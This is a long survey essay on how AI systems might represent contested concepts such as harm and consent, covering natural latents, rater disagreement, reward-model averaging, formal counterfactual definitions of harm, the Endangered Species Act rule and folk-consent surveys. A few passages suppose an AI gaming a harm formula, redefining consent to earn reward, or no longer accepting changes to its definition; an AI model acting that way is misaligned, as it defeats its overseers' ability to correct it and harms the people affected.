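De Blanc's method always returns some translation between two models of the world, though it may be a poor one. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, and David Lorell examine when a good translation must exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they will observe but may explain it with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

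- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, seeing one part gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Redundancy rarely holds exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, using the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xᵢ. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

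The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it alone. Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's latent has to carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and that includes any latent that each part determines. It is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent must be a function of his in both cases. If Bob's latent also satisfies redundancy, each latent can be computed from the other.

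Temperature meets both conditions almost perfectly. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two regions, some distance apart, of a sealed container of gas at equilibrium. Measuring either region gives nearly the same temperature, which satisfies redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the state of one region provides almost no further information about the other, which satisfies mediation. If an alien physicist with no word for temperature had a variable that accounted for everything the two regions have in common, that variable would still determine the temperature.

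The theorem also allows for small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. She starts out thinking every possible bias equally likely. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, and the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

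Consent fails as a latent if X₁ and X₂ are physical parts of the scene, such as the signed form and a recording of the operation. A forced signature can look just like a free one, and the surgeon makes the same cuts either way, so neither part reveals whether the patient consented. Mediation also fails, because knowing that the patient consented doesn't explain why the surgeon operates on the same knee that the form names. Adding the type of operation to the latent would explain the match, but the recording still wouldn't reveal whether the patient consented.

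The conditions come closer to holding if X₁ and X₂ are human judgments. Suppose two panels of informed people consider the same cases, each finds consent in half of them, and they disagree about one case in ten. One panel's verdict then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other's, about eight times as much as in the coin example. The verdicts are partly redundant, but that redundancy depends on who is on the panels. If the panels came from countries with different rules on how much a patient must know, they would disagree more often about the same cases.

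Agreement between the panels doesn't solve the hospital robot's problem either, because both may have reached their verdicts without hearing about the threats. The theorem doesn't specify which people and which evidence count.

### When the learner and the person see different things

A learner can also go wrong by assuming that people see a situation as it does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without realising what it is. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

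The experiment used three simple mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, but some had light-blue notches that a walker could pass through. Some simulated walkers understood the notches, while others treated each block as solid. In two mazes, walkers could reach the pink goal only through a notch. A walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches therefore went to yellow twice and to pink once.

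The researchers compared two ways of working out what a walker wanted. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the rewards R that best explain a path ζ and assumes that the walker knows the real maze:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

Their own method also infers T̃, the maze as the walker understands it:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

The standard learner inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred pink. Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this hardest case, 70 percent of them identified the walker's preference, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the three easier ones. Their answers correlated more strongly with the joint learner's (0.970) than with the standard learner's (0.757), though each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The researchers had also built in the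 one distinction that mattered, which was whether someone saw the notches. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might or might not notice.

The maze is also an easier problem than consent or harm because the walker is missing a fact, and would presumably use the notches after learning about them. Two people who disagree about whether a white lie harms anyone may know the same facts. A learner could model what each of them counts as harm, but it would still need a basis for choosing between their standards.

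The 2023 experiment is now mainly of historical interest. A follow-up, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), argued more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. More recent work, such as *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026), looks at how to repair a mismatch during a conversation. In a hypothetical example from that paper, someone asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text.

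Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system display its interpretation as a list of features, preferred values, constraints and priorities. The user can then correct the interpretation directly, instead of asking for one poster after another. For example, they might point to a poster they like, rank readability above novelty, or tell the system to imagine a child looking from across a hallway. The user and the system can stop once their remaining differences no longer matter for the task. Subramonyam and colleagues present this as a framework and illustrate it by reinterpreting problems that users had with three existing tools. They don't assume that the displayed list reflects what happens inside the model.

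This should work well for posters, because the person who asked is the authority on what they meant by "appealing". It is less clear how it would work for consent. A surgeon can tell a system what she means by the word, but what counts as consent also depends on her patients and the law.

### How far raters disagree

People disagree about what is harmful, so a model trained on their ratings may not learn a single concept of harm. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images along with their prompts. The raters' reliability was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This figure probably overstates disagreement about ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

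The average differences between groups were small. Women gave a higher harm score than men with a probability of 0.55, and Black raters gave a higher score than White raters with a probability of 0.57. Both gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful *other* people would find the image. But small differences can matter near the cutoff between safe and unsafe. In simulations, five-person panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged for bias between 24 and 28 images that panels drawn from everyone else would pass.

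Knowing someone's demographic group doesn't reveal much about what they will consider toxic or harmful. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and found that men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. But within each group, reliability among raters was only 0.33 to 0.44. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The content of the prompt explained about 27 percent of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent, or 7 percent with combinations of traits included. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle-to-high range of harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often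 in self-harm cases.

People may agree on which things are more harmful than others without agreeing on which are harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, four raters put categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. When they judged individual answers as harmful or safe, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.31, and they disagreed about 143 of 525 answers. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, an AI could recover the order of the categories from any one of these raters, but not the cutoff between harmful and safe.

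Some disagreement between raters has nothing to do with values. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge the AI's reply. Others objected when the AI changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, and the policy didn't make clear whether that was enough. Millennials tended to judge a friendly, evasive reply to a flat-earther unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. Better instructions can fix misreadings and a clearer policy can fix ambiguities, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a policy often means choosing between people's values.

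### What averaging does to the concept

Developers usually combine the ratings into a single verdict or reward model. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda score, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda score is the average probability that it beats another answer.

Suppose a user asks a risky question about drugs, and raters compare three responses in pairs, with each pair compared equally often. The responses are a refusal, an answer with a warning, and an answer without a warning. Sixty percent of raters prefer them in that order. The other 40 percent like the answer with a warning best and the refusal least. The refusal beats each alternative 60 percent of the time, so its average win rate is 60 percent. The answer with a warning beats the refusal 40 percent of the time and the answer without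 a warning every time, so its average win rate is 70 percent. The model therefore learns to answer with a warning, although most raters would rather it refused.

That may be a reasonable compromise, since the warning is nobody's last choice. But if the developers had left out the plain answer, the refusal would have won by 60 to 40. So what the model learns about harm depends partly on which alternatives the raters saw. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can also erase preferences that are rare but important.

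An averaged concept may not fit anyone well. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, which preferred short, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model correctly predicted 56.2 percent of the best-served group's choices and 40.3 percent of the worst-served group's. Its overall accuracy was 46.9 percent, worse than a coin toss. Using separate reward models for different clusters of preferences raised accuracy to between 63.5 and 73.1 percent. The simulation was small and tested preferences about style, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how large it is for the concept of harm.

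Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on toxicity ratings, using five methods to handle disagreement in the ratings, and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

| How the developers handle disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority verdict | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's verdict | 0.146 |
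| Use only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every rating, but majority voting did worse. If three raters give scores of 1, 1 and 4, the average still reflects the third rater's concern, while the majority score drops it. Using only unanimous ratings also discarded most of the data, because raters differed by at least a point on about 85 percent of the answers. But another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity, so the experiment doesn't show whose concept of toxicity the models had learned.

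Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that a text counts as unsafe if it breaks any group's rule. This would preserve concerns that a majority vote erases. However, it can only widen the concept of harm, so it would not help a group that considers the majority too cautious.

### Research that leaves values undefined

Few researchers say what the ratings are supposed to measure. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences in place of values, and 91 percent didn't specify whose values they meant. Just over half treated values as static, which amounts to choosing a rigid reading without arguing for it.

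The review probably overstates how far the whole field relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, at least three of which are about training AI on human preferences, and sampled papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited them. They also had trouble applying their own categories. The two reviewers of each paper agreed only about 75 percent of the time on whether it defined value at all.

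## Fixing a formal definition, tested on harm

Developers can write a definition of harm and have an AI apply it, rather than let the AI learn whatever its raters happened to mean by the word. The raters' disagreements would then matter less, and mathematicians could prove how a system using the definition would behave. Philosophers have tried to define harm for decades, and since 2022 computer scientists have turned some of their definitions into formulas.

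### The counterfactual comparative account

Most of these formulas come from the counterfactual comparative account, which compares how well off someone is with how well off they would otherwise have been. An act harms a person if they would have been better off without it, and the difference is the amount of harm:

harm = max(0, welfare without the act − welfare with the act)

Suppose a driver breaks a cyclist's leg, and the cyclist's welfare falls from 10 to 6. The harm is 4. If an act leaves someone better off, the harm is zero. Adam Wingårdh, who criticises counterfactual accounts of harm in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026), says they are still dominant in philosophy.

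The account gives strange results when a second cause would have had the same effect. In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account seems to imply that the heart attack did him no harm. A contract killer could likewise claim to have done no harm if a second killer was waiting to kill the same victim.

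The counterfactual comparative account also treats a failure to help as a harm. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them for himself. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) describes such cases as one of the most serious challenges to the account.

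A further problem concerns people who would not otherwise have existed. Harman (2004), in *Can we harm and benefit in creating?*, considers a policy permitting radioactive waste that is convenient now but will make people ill generations later. The policy also changes industry and individual lives, so different people meet and have different children. If the people who fall ill have lives worth living, they can't say they would have been better off without the policy, because they would never have been born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the resulting conflict of intuitions: giving someone a flawed but worthwhile life doesn't make things worse for that person, yet some acts that do this seem wrong.

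This could be a serious loophole for an AI that plans far ahead. Any large policy affects who is born, so after a few generations almost everyone alive might owe their existence to it. An AI that minimised counterfactual harm would then have almost no reason to care what the policy did to them.

Elizabeth Harman's own definition leaves out the comparison. On her view, someone who causes another person pain, disease, disability or death harms them, whatever would have happened otherwise. This covers the radioactive waste case, but it seems to miss harms that leave the victim well off. If a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings, the winner is still rich, but the theft seems harmful, as Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) point out in *Counterfactual harm*.

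### Richens, Beard and Thompson's definition

Richens and his co-authors therefore keep the comparison and express it with a causal model. Such a model consists of variables and the equations by which some of them determine others, including hidden factors such as a patient's genes. With the model, an AI can work out what would probably have happened if it had acted differently. The comparison is with a default action ā, which the user chooses for each case. If the AI took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

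h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. U is the affected person's utility, and P is the probability of y* given what actually happened. An AI can also calculate the expected harm before it acts by averaging h over the possible outcomes.

The main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients recover, but half of those killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it.

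| | Patients who recover | Patients saved by the treatment | Patients killed who would have recovered untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

If surviving is worth 1, dying is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. An AI that only maximises the recovery rate has no reason to share that preference. Richens and colleagues propose that it maximise U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the AI's aversion to harm. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the AI prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

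They also applied the formula to a model of patients' responses to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3. Near the most effective dose, lowering the dose enough to lose only 2 percent of the benefit removed 90 percent of the expected harm, measured against taking no drug.

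Risk aversion doesn't have the same effect as aversion to harm. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, and her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant that penalises variation in her return never makes the trade, because shrinking or cancelling the investment reduces the variation and the extra $10 doesn't. An assistant with enough aversion to harm takes the $10, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off than if the assistant had left her money alone.

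### What the theorem shows

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective reward needless harm. An objective does this when a policy can be optimal for it even though another action would serve the person at least as well on average and harm them less. Retraining the system after the change doesn't remove the problem. The theorem assumes that the system has at least two options besides the default, and that people care about outcomes and not only about which action the system takes.

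For example, suppose developers notice the problem with treatment 2 and subtract half a point for every death that follows it. Treatment 1 now scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the AI correctly chooses treatment 1. Then the treatments change, so that treatment 1 kills a fifth of patients and cures the rest, while treatment 2 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the others. Both recovery rates are still 80 percent, so the new data leave the scores unchanged. The AI goes on choosing treatment 1, which now kills patients who would have recovered.

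A reward model trained on people's ratings has the same weakness if it scores only the situation, the action and the result. However, the theorem guarantees only that a harmful change exists, not that it is likely. It also relies on Richens and colleagues' definition of harm, so someone who rejects that definition needn't accept the conclusion.

Counterfactual reasoning also needs information that experiments can't supply, because no patient can both take a treatment and go without it. If doctors knew only that 50 percent of untreated patients and 80 percent of treated patients recover, the share of patients who would recover without the treatment but die with it could be anything from 0 to 20 percent. Richens and colleagues mostly assume that the AI already knows the correct causal model.

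### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote Bradley's verdict that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" which philosophers should replace with better-behaved concepts. They think that a better account of causation can save it. Their definition uses a default utility d instead of a default action. An act harms someone if

- the outcome's utility for that person is below d, and
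- the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the act, but some other facts can be held as they actually were. Batman was already dead when the cannonball hit him, so it didn't kill him. If we keep it fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

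The default utility explains why Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect any, so his default is to go without them. If he were Batman's caddy and received new clubs every season, his default would be to get them, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where waiters don't expect one. The two restaurant cases have the same causal structure, so the verdicts differ only because the defaults differ.

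Beckers and colleagues also describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence, which injures him much less than the collision would have. If his default is to be uninjured, the car has harmed him, but it hasn't *strictly* harmed him, because its only other option would have left him worse off. Bob replies that the car had a third option, which was to alert him so that he could swerve round the obstacle. Adding this option to the model makes the harm strict. The definition doesn't settle whether Bob is right, but it shows that the dispute is about which options the car had.

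### Where the two definitions differ

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern return to the two treatments. They measure harm as how far the actual outcome's utility falls below the default utility d or the better outcome's utility, whichever is lower. They set d to the utility of being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment.

| | Harm according to Richens and colleagues | Harm according to Beckers and colleagues |
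|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Treatment 1 leaves 20 percent of patients to die, and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, or 16 percent of all patients. When treatment 2 kills a patient, it causes that death even if the disease would have killed the patient later. The figures assume that the hidden factors behind each treatment's success are independent.

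Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody counts as harming nobody. By their method, withholding both treatments would harm 46 percent of patients, since half would die and at least one treatment would have saved 92 percent of those. The objection works against an AI that only minimises harm. But an AI that maximises U − λh would give withholding both treatments a score of 0.5. It would prefer this to treatment 2 only if λ were above 3, and would never prefer it to treatment 1.

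In reply, Richens and colleagues argue that people usually judge a medicine's harms against a placebo. If treatment 1 fails a patient whom treatment 2 would have cured, doctors call treatment 1 less effective, not harmful. They also give a case in which they think the rival definition finds harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The rival definition lets us imagine a rescue while holding fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. The rescue would then have succeeded, so under this definition the officer's decision caused the death and harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues find no harm, because the soldier would have died either way.

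Their verdict seems right for the officer, but the heart attack does seem to harm Batman, who would also have died either way. To get that result, Richens and colleagues let the user choose which causal paths between an act and its outcome to ignore. They show why this choice is necessary with two cases that have identical causal models. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob painlessly to save him from being tortured to death. Most people would say the thief harmed Bob, but Richens and colleagues think the shooter didn't, in the sense that matters morally. A formula that uses only causes and utilities must give the same answer in both cases.

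### Work since 2025

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found that choosing the less harmful option can lead in a circle. In their example, hypothetical patients with latent tuberculosis have three options. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
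| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

If each patient's results under the three options are independent, strong antibiotics beat no treatment for 58 percent of patients, weak antibiotics beat strong ones for 58 percent, and no treatment beats weak antibiotics for 69 percent. A hospital that switched whenever the new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, ending up with a worse option than the one it started with.

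The circle arises because the hospital changes its baseline at each step and ignores how much better or worse off each patient is. Richens and colleagues' formula takes the size of the difference into account, and with one fixed baseline it gives each option a single score, so it can't produce a circle. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm as a fall in average utility, which also avoids the circle. But their definition can't distinguish between two treatments with the same recovery rate, and counterfactual harm was introduced to make that distinction.

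Other researchers have used the definitions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers systems that learn by trial and error, and measures how many people do worse under an action that is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an outsider can estimate from an AI's behaviour how much harm it expects its decisions to cause. In a 2026 expansion of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues address a debate about whether doctors should give extra weight to patients who die from a treatment but would have survived without it. They argue that giving this extra weight amounts to a simple version of Richens and colleagues' rule and has the same weaknesses.

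### What someone still has to choose

A formula for harm still depends on an observer, because someone has to choose the default against which harm is measured, and that choice can reverse a decision. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay stable on medication, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that will probably cure them but might kill them. Suppose the risk of death is 10 percent. If the default is full health, the medication does a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of 0.1, so an AI that minimises harm operates. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default becomes 0.5, the medication does no harm and the operation an expected harm of 0.05, so the AI keeps the patient on medication, even though the disease and the operation are the same.

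Someone also has to decide how to measure welfare. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own utility, but suggest that a parent's might be better for judging whether going without ice cream harms a child. Supporters of the counterfactual account often say it is neutral between theories of well-being, but De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is an illusion.

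Finally, someone has to decide whose interests count and how to add them up. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers a judge who can harm the public by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or harm the arrested person by detaining them unnecessarily. Someone has to set a numerical penalty for each harm. Beckers and colleagues propose an extra penalty for policies that fall too heavily on particular groups, and their method requires a list of these groups in advance.

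They also use defaults to explain why a hospital shouldn't kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and give his organs to five dying patients. They say that if everyone's default is to stay in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. But if the hospital leaves Billy alone, the patients will die, and his organs would have saved them. By the definition, leaving him alone therefore harms the patients, unless their default is the death they face without a transplant. That default is close to the do-nothing baseline that Beckers and colleagues rejected for the two treatments. The natural defence, that patients have a claim to available medicine but not to another person's organs, is a judgment about rights.

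The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg put this judgment into the definition itself. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he argued that the criminal law should understand harm as a *wrongful* setback to someone's interests, roughly one that violates their rights. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but the competitor hasn't wronged them. Feinberg's definition handles the golf clubs and the organs easily, but an AI would need a theory of rights to apply it. Applying the formulas takes one too, since people rely on their views about rights when they choose a default.

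### Harm in the Endangered Species Act

Lawmakers face the same choices. The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to "take" protected wildlife, and its definition of "take" includes harming an animal as well as hunting, shooting, wounding or trapping it. For decades, a federal regulation defined harm to include significant habitat changes that actually killed or injured wildlife, for example by preventing animals from breeding or feeding. A company could therefore break the law by cutting down a forest that protected owls depended on, even if it never touched the owls directly.

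Landowners and timber interests challenged the regulation, but the Supreme Court upheld it six to three in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). The majority reasoned that to harm something ordinarily means to hurt or damage it, directly or indirectly, and deferred to the government's interpretation as reasonable. In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that "take" is an old word for capturing or killing wild animals, and that "harm" in this law covers only acts aimed at particular animals.

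In April 2025 the federal wildlife agencies proposed to rescind the definition without replacing it, arguing that Scalia's reading was better. The year before, the Supreme Court had ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The agencies finalised the change on July 10, 2026, and it took effect on September 14, according to *ESA Harm Rule Reshapes Wildlife Protection* (Jones, 2026). Federal agencies must still avoid destroying habitat that the government has designated as critical.

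The word "harm" remains in the Act, but people disagree about what it now covers. Jones writes that a change to habitat counts only if the facts show direct injury or death. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Trump Allows Habitat Destruction in Endangered Species Rollback* (2026) describes destroying a nest or habitat as legal unless intentional. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026) says the rule removes nearly all habitat protections. Another of the society's summaries, *Trump Sets Endangered Species Rules on Path to Supreme Court* (2026), reported in July that swift legal challenges were likely.

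Either formal definition could express much of this dispute, but neither could settle it. If a company fells a forest and an owl starves, the felling harmed the owl on the simple counterfactual account, because the owl would have been better off if the trees had stayed. To count only direct effects, a programmer can exclude the causal path that runs through the habitat, and the felling no longer counts as harm. Neither formula has a term for intention, so a programmer would have to add one to express Scalia's view.

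Suppose a company installed an AI in 2020 to manage its forests and avoid harm as the regulation then defined it. That definition is now out of date if the AI's purpose was to keep the company within the law, but it still works if the purpose was to protect owls, because owls starve without a habitat however the regulation defines harm.

### Harmlessness as a training target

AI developers have mostly used the word "harmless" without any such formula. Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021 that language models should be helpful, honest and harmless, and many others adopted these aims. As Smart and colleagues report, Lindström and colleagues (2024) argue that training models to meet these aims oversimplifies harm and makes it a vague and inconsistent target. They also object that such training selects the "least harmful option" without trying to understand and prevent the deeper causes of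 harm. Training on comparisons makes this easy, because a rater can pick the less harmful of two bad answers without recording what was wrong with either.

A rough formal definition has the advantage that people can inspect and correct it. Beckers and colleagues argue that people can't properly debate whether something caused harm until they make the causal structure explicit. Bob and the car manufacturer can point to the option they disagree about, and a hospital's critics can ask why its default is no treatment. If a reward model has learned a bad baseline from thousands of ratings, nobody can simply look it up and change it.

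But people can correct the definition only if they notice the mistake and the AI still accepts changes. The loophole about future people might not show in an AI's behaviour for generations. A capable AI might also find ways to score well on the formula that nobody had considered, much as a hospital could avoid harming patients by treating none. So the best argument for a formal definition supports one that people keep revising, and counts against having an AI apply a definition regardless of what people later say.

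## Keeping ordinary usage, tested on consent

Developers can also leave words like "harm" and "consent" undefined. The AI would then mean by them whatever competent speakers without special training mean, without adopting a theory of what harm or consent really is. If someone told it to get a patient's consent, it would do roughly what a nurse would do given the same instruction.

When an AI keeps the ordinary meaning of a word, people know what they are asking for. A patient who tells a hospital's AI not to share her records without her consent has no formula in mind and would be surprised to learn that the AI had used one. Developers also don't have to wait for philosophers to agree on whether consent is a state of mind or an act that expresses one. And ordinary usage makes it harder for an AI to redefine a word to suit its goal. An AI rewarded for each completed operation might work out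 a theory on which coming to the hospital counts as consent, but any fluent speaker can see that this is wrong without refuting the theory.

Consent is a hard test for this option because ordinary speakers use the word differently from many of the philosophers and judges who rely on it.

### What people count as consent

On the main philosophical view, consent matters because it expresses a person's autonomous will, so people must give it knowingly, competently and freely. On this view, a lie can undermine consent as much as a threat can. In *Commonsense Consent*, the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers (2020) tested whether Americans agree. In one of her surveys, 97 people read about Marvin, who is considering optional ankle surgery but would refuse it if he had to pay himself. His doctor knows that the insurance won't cover the operation but tells Marvin that it will, and Marvin says yes. Participants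 rated how far Marvin had consented, from 0 to 100. Sixty-six percent chose a number above 50, and 35 percent chose 100.

Other lies produced similar results.

| The lie | People surveyed | Average consent rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Police say they are searching a flat for drugs, but they want to find guns | 58 | 82 |
| A man tells a woman who refuses to sleep with married men that he is single | 100 | 77 |
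| A seller says that a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 |
| A surgeon says that insurance will cover an operation | 97 | 67 |
| A man with HIV says that he is healthy, and infects his partner | 52 | 49 |

Participants didn't excuse the liars. In the case of the married man, only 12 percent rated the woman's consent below 50, but participants as a whole rated the wrongness of his behaviour at an average of 85 out of 100. Sommers also ran five of the scenarios with a nationally representative sample of 252 people, and most of them saw consent in all five.

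Participants may have meant only that the person had said yes. To check this, Sommers had 111 people read about either the married man or a man who threatens to spread a woman's embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. An earlier group had rated the lie and the threat as about equally wrong. The woman agrees in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat.

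Most people think some lies do defeat consent. When a woman agreed to sex with a man she took for her boyfriend, but who was really his twin brother, the average rating was 26. Sommers ran her last study, with 604 people, to find what makes such lies different. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical demonstration because he wants students to learn something. Some participants read that the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything new. Others read that the professor promised to examine Brett's abdomen and then examined his ears. Participants saw less consent when the lie was about the body part, even though they thought Brett cared less about that than about whether the students learned something.

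Sommers concludes that most people think a lie defeats consent if it changes what the act essentially is, even if the deceived person cared more about something else. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that this explanation is circular unless researchers can measure what is essential to an act without relying on judgments about consent.

The answers also depend on the question. In another of Sommers's scenarios, a surgeon tells the same lie about insurance to a patient, who then agrees to have a bunion removed while she is under anaesthetic for something else. Participants rated her consent at only 42 on average. They also read that battery means intentionally touching someone without their authorisation, and when asked to imagine themselves as jurors, 60% said the surgeon had committed battery. So an AI might get different answers if it asked people about "consent"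 than if it asked about "authorisation".

### Being able to decide and actually deciding

Consent can go wrong even when no one lies. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) asked whether people also expect consent to come from a properly made decision. Participants read one of three versions of a story. In the first, the person weighs up the options and says yes. In the second, the person could do this but says yes without thinking at all. In the third, the person cannot weigh up the options. Participants rated whether the consent was valid on a scale from 1 to 7.

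| Experiment | Thinks it through | Could, but doesn't | Is unable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery that is the wrong choice for anyone who doesn't think it through (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Letting someone sell a bracelet (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the second experiment, Marvin agreed to surgery on impulse, under pressure from friends, out of superstition or without informing himself. Participants read that he would have refused if he had thought about it properly. They still rated his consent about as valid as when he had thought carefully. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers conclude that people think valid consent requires the ability to decide well, but mostly not the use of that ability.

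Many philosophers and bioethicists hold that consent also requires the decision to be rational or to reflect the person's own values. Ordinary usage seems the safer guide for an AI here, because a system that discounted all impulsive consent could overrule competent adults whenever it thought they had chosen badly.

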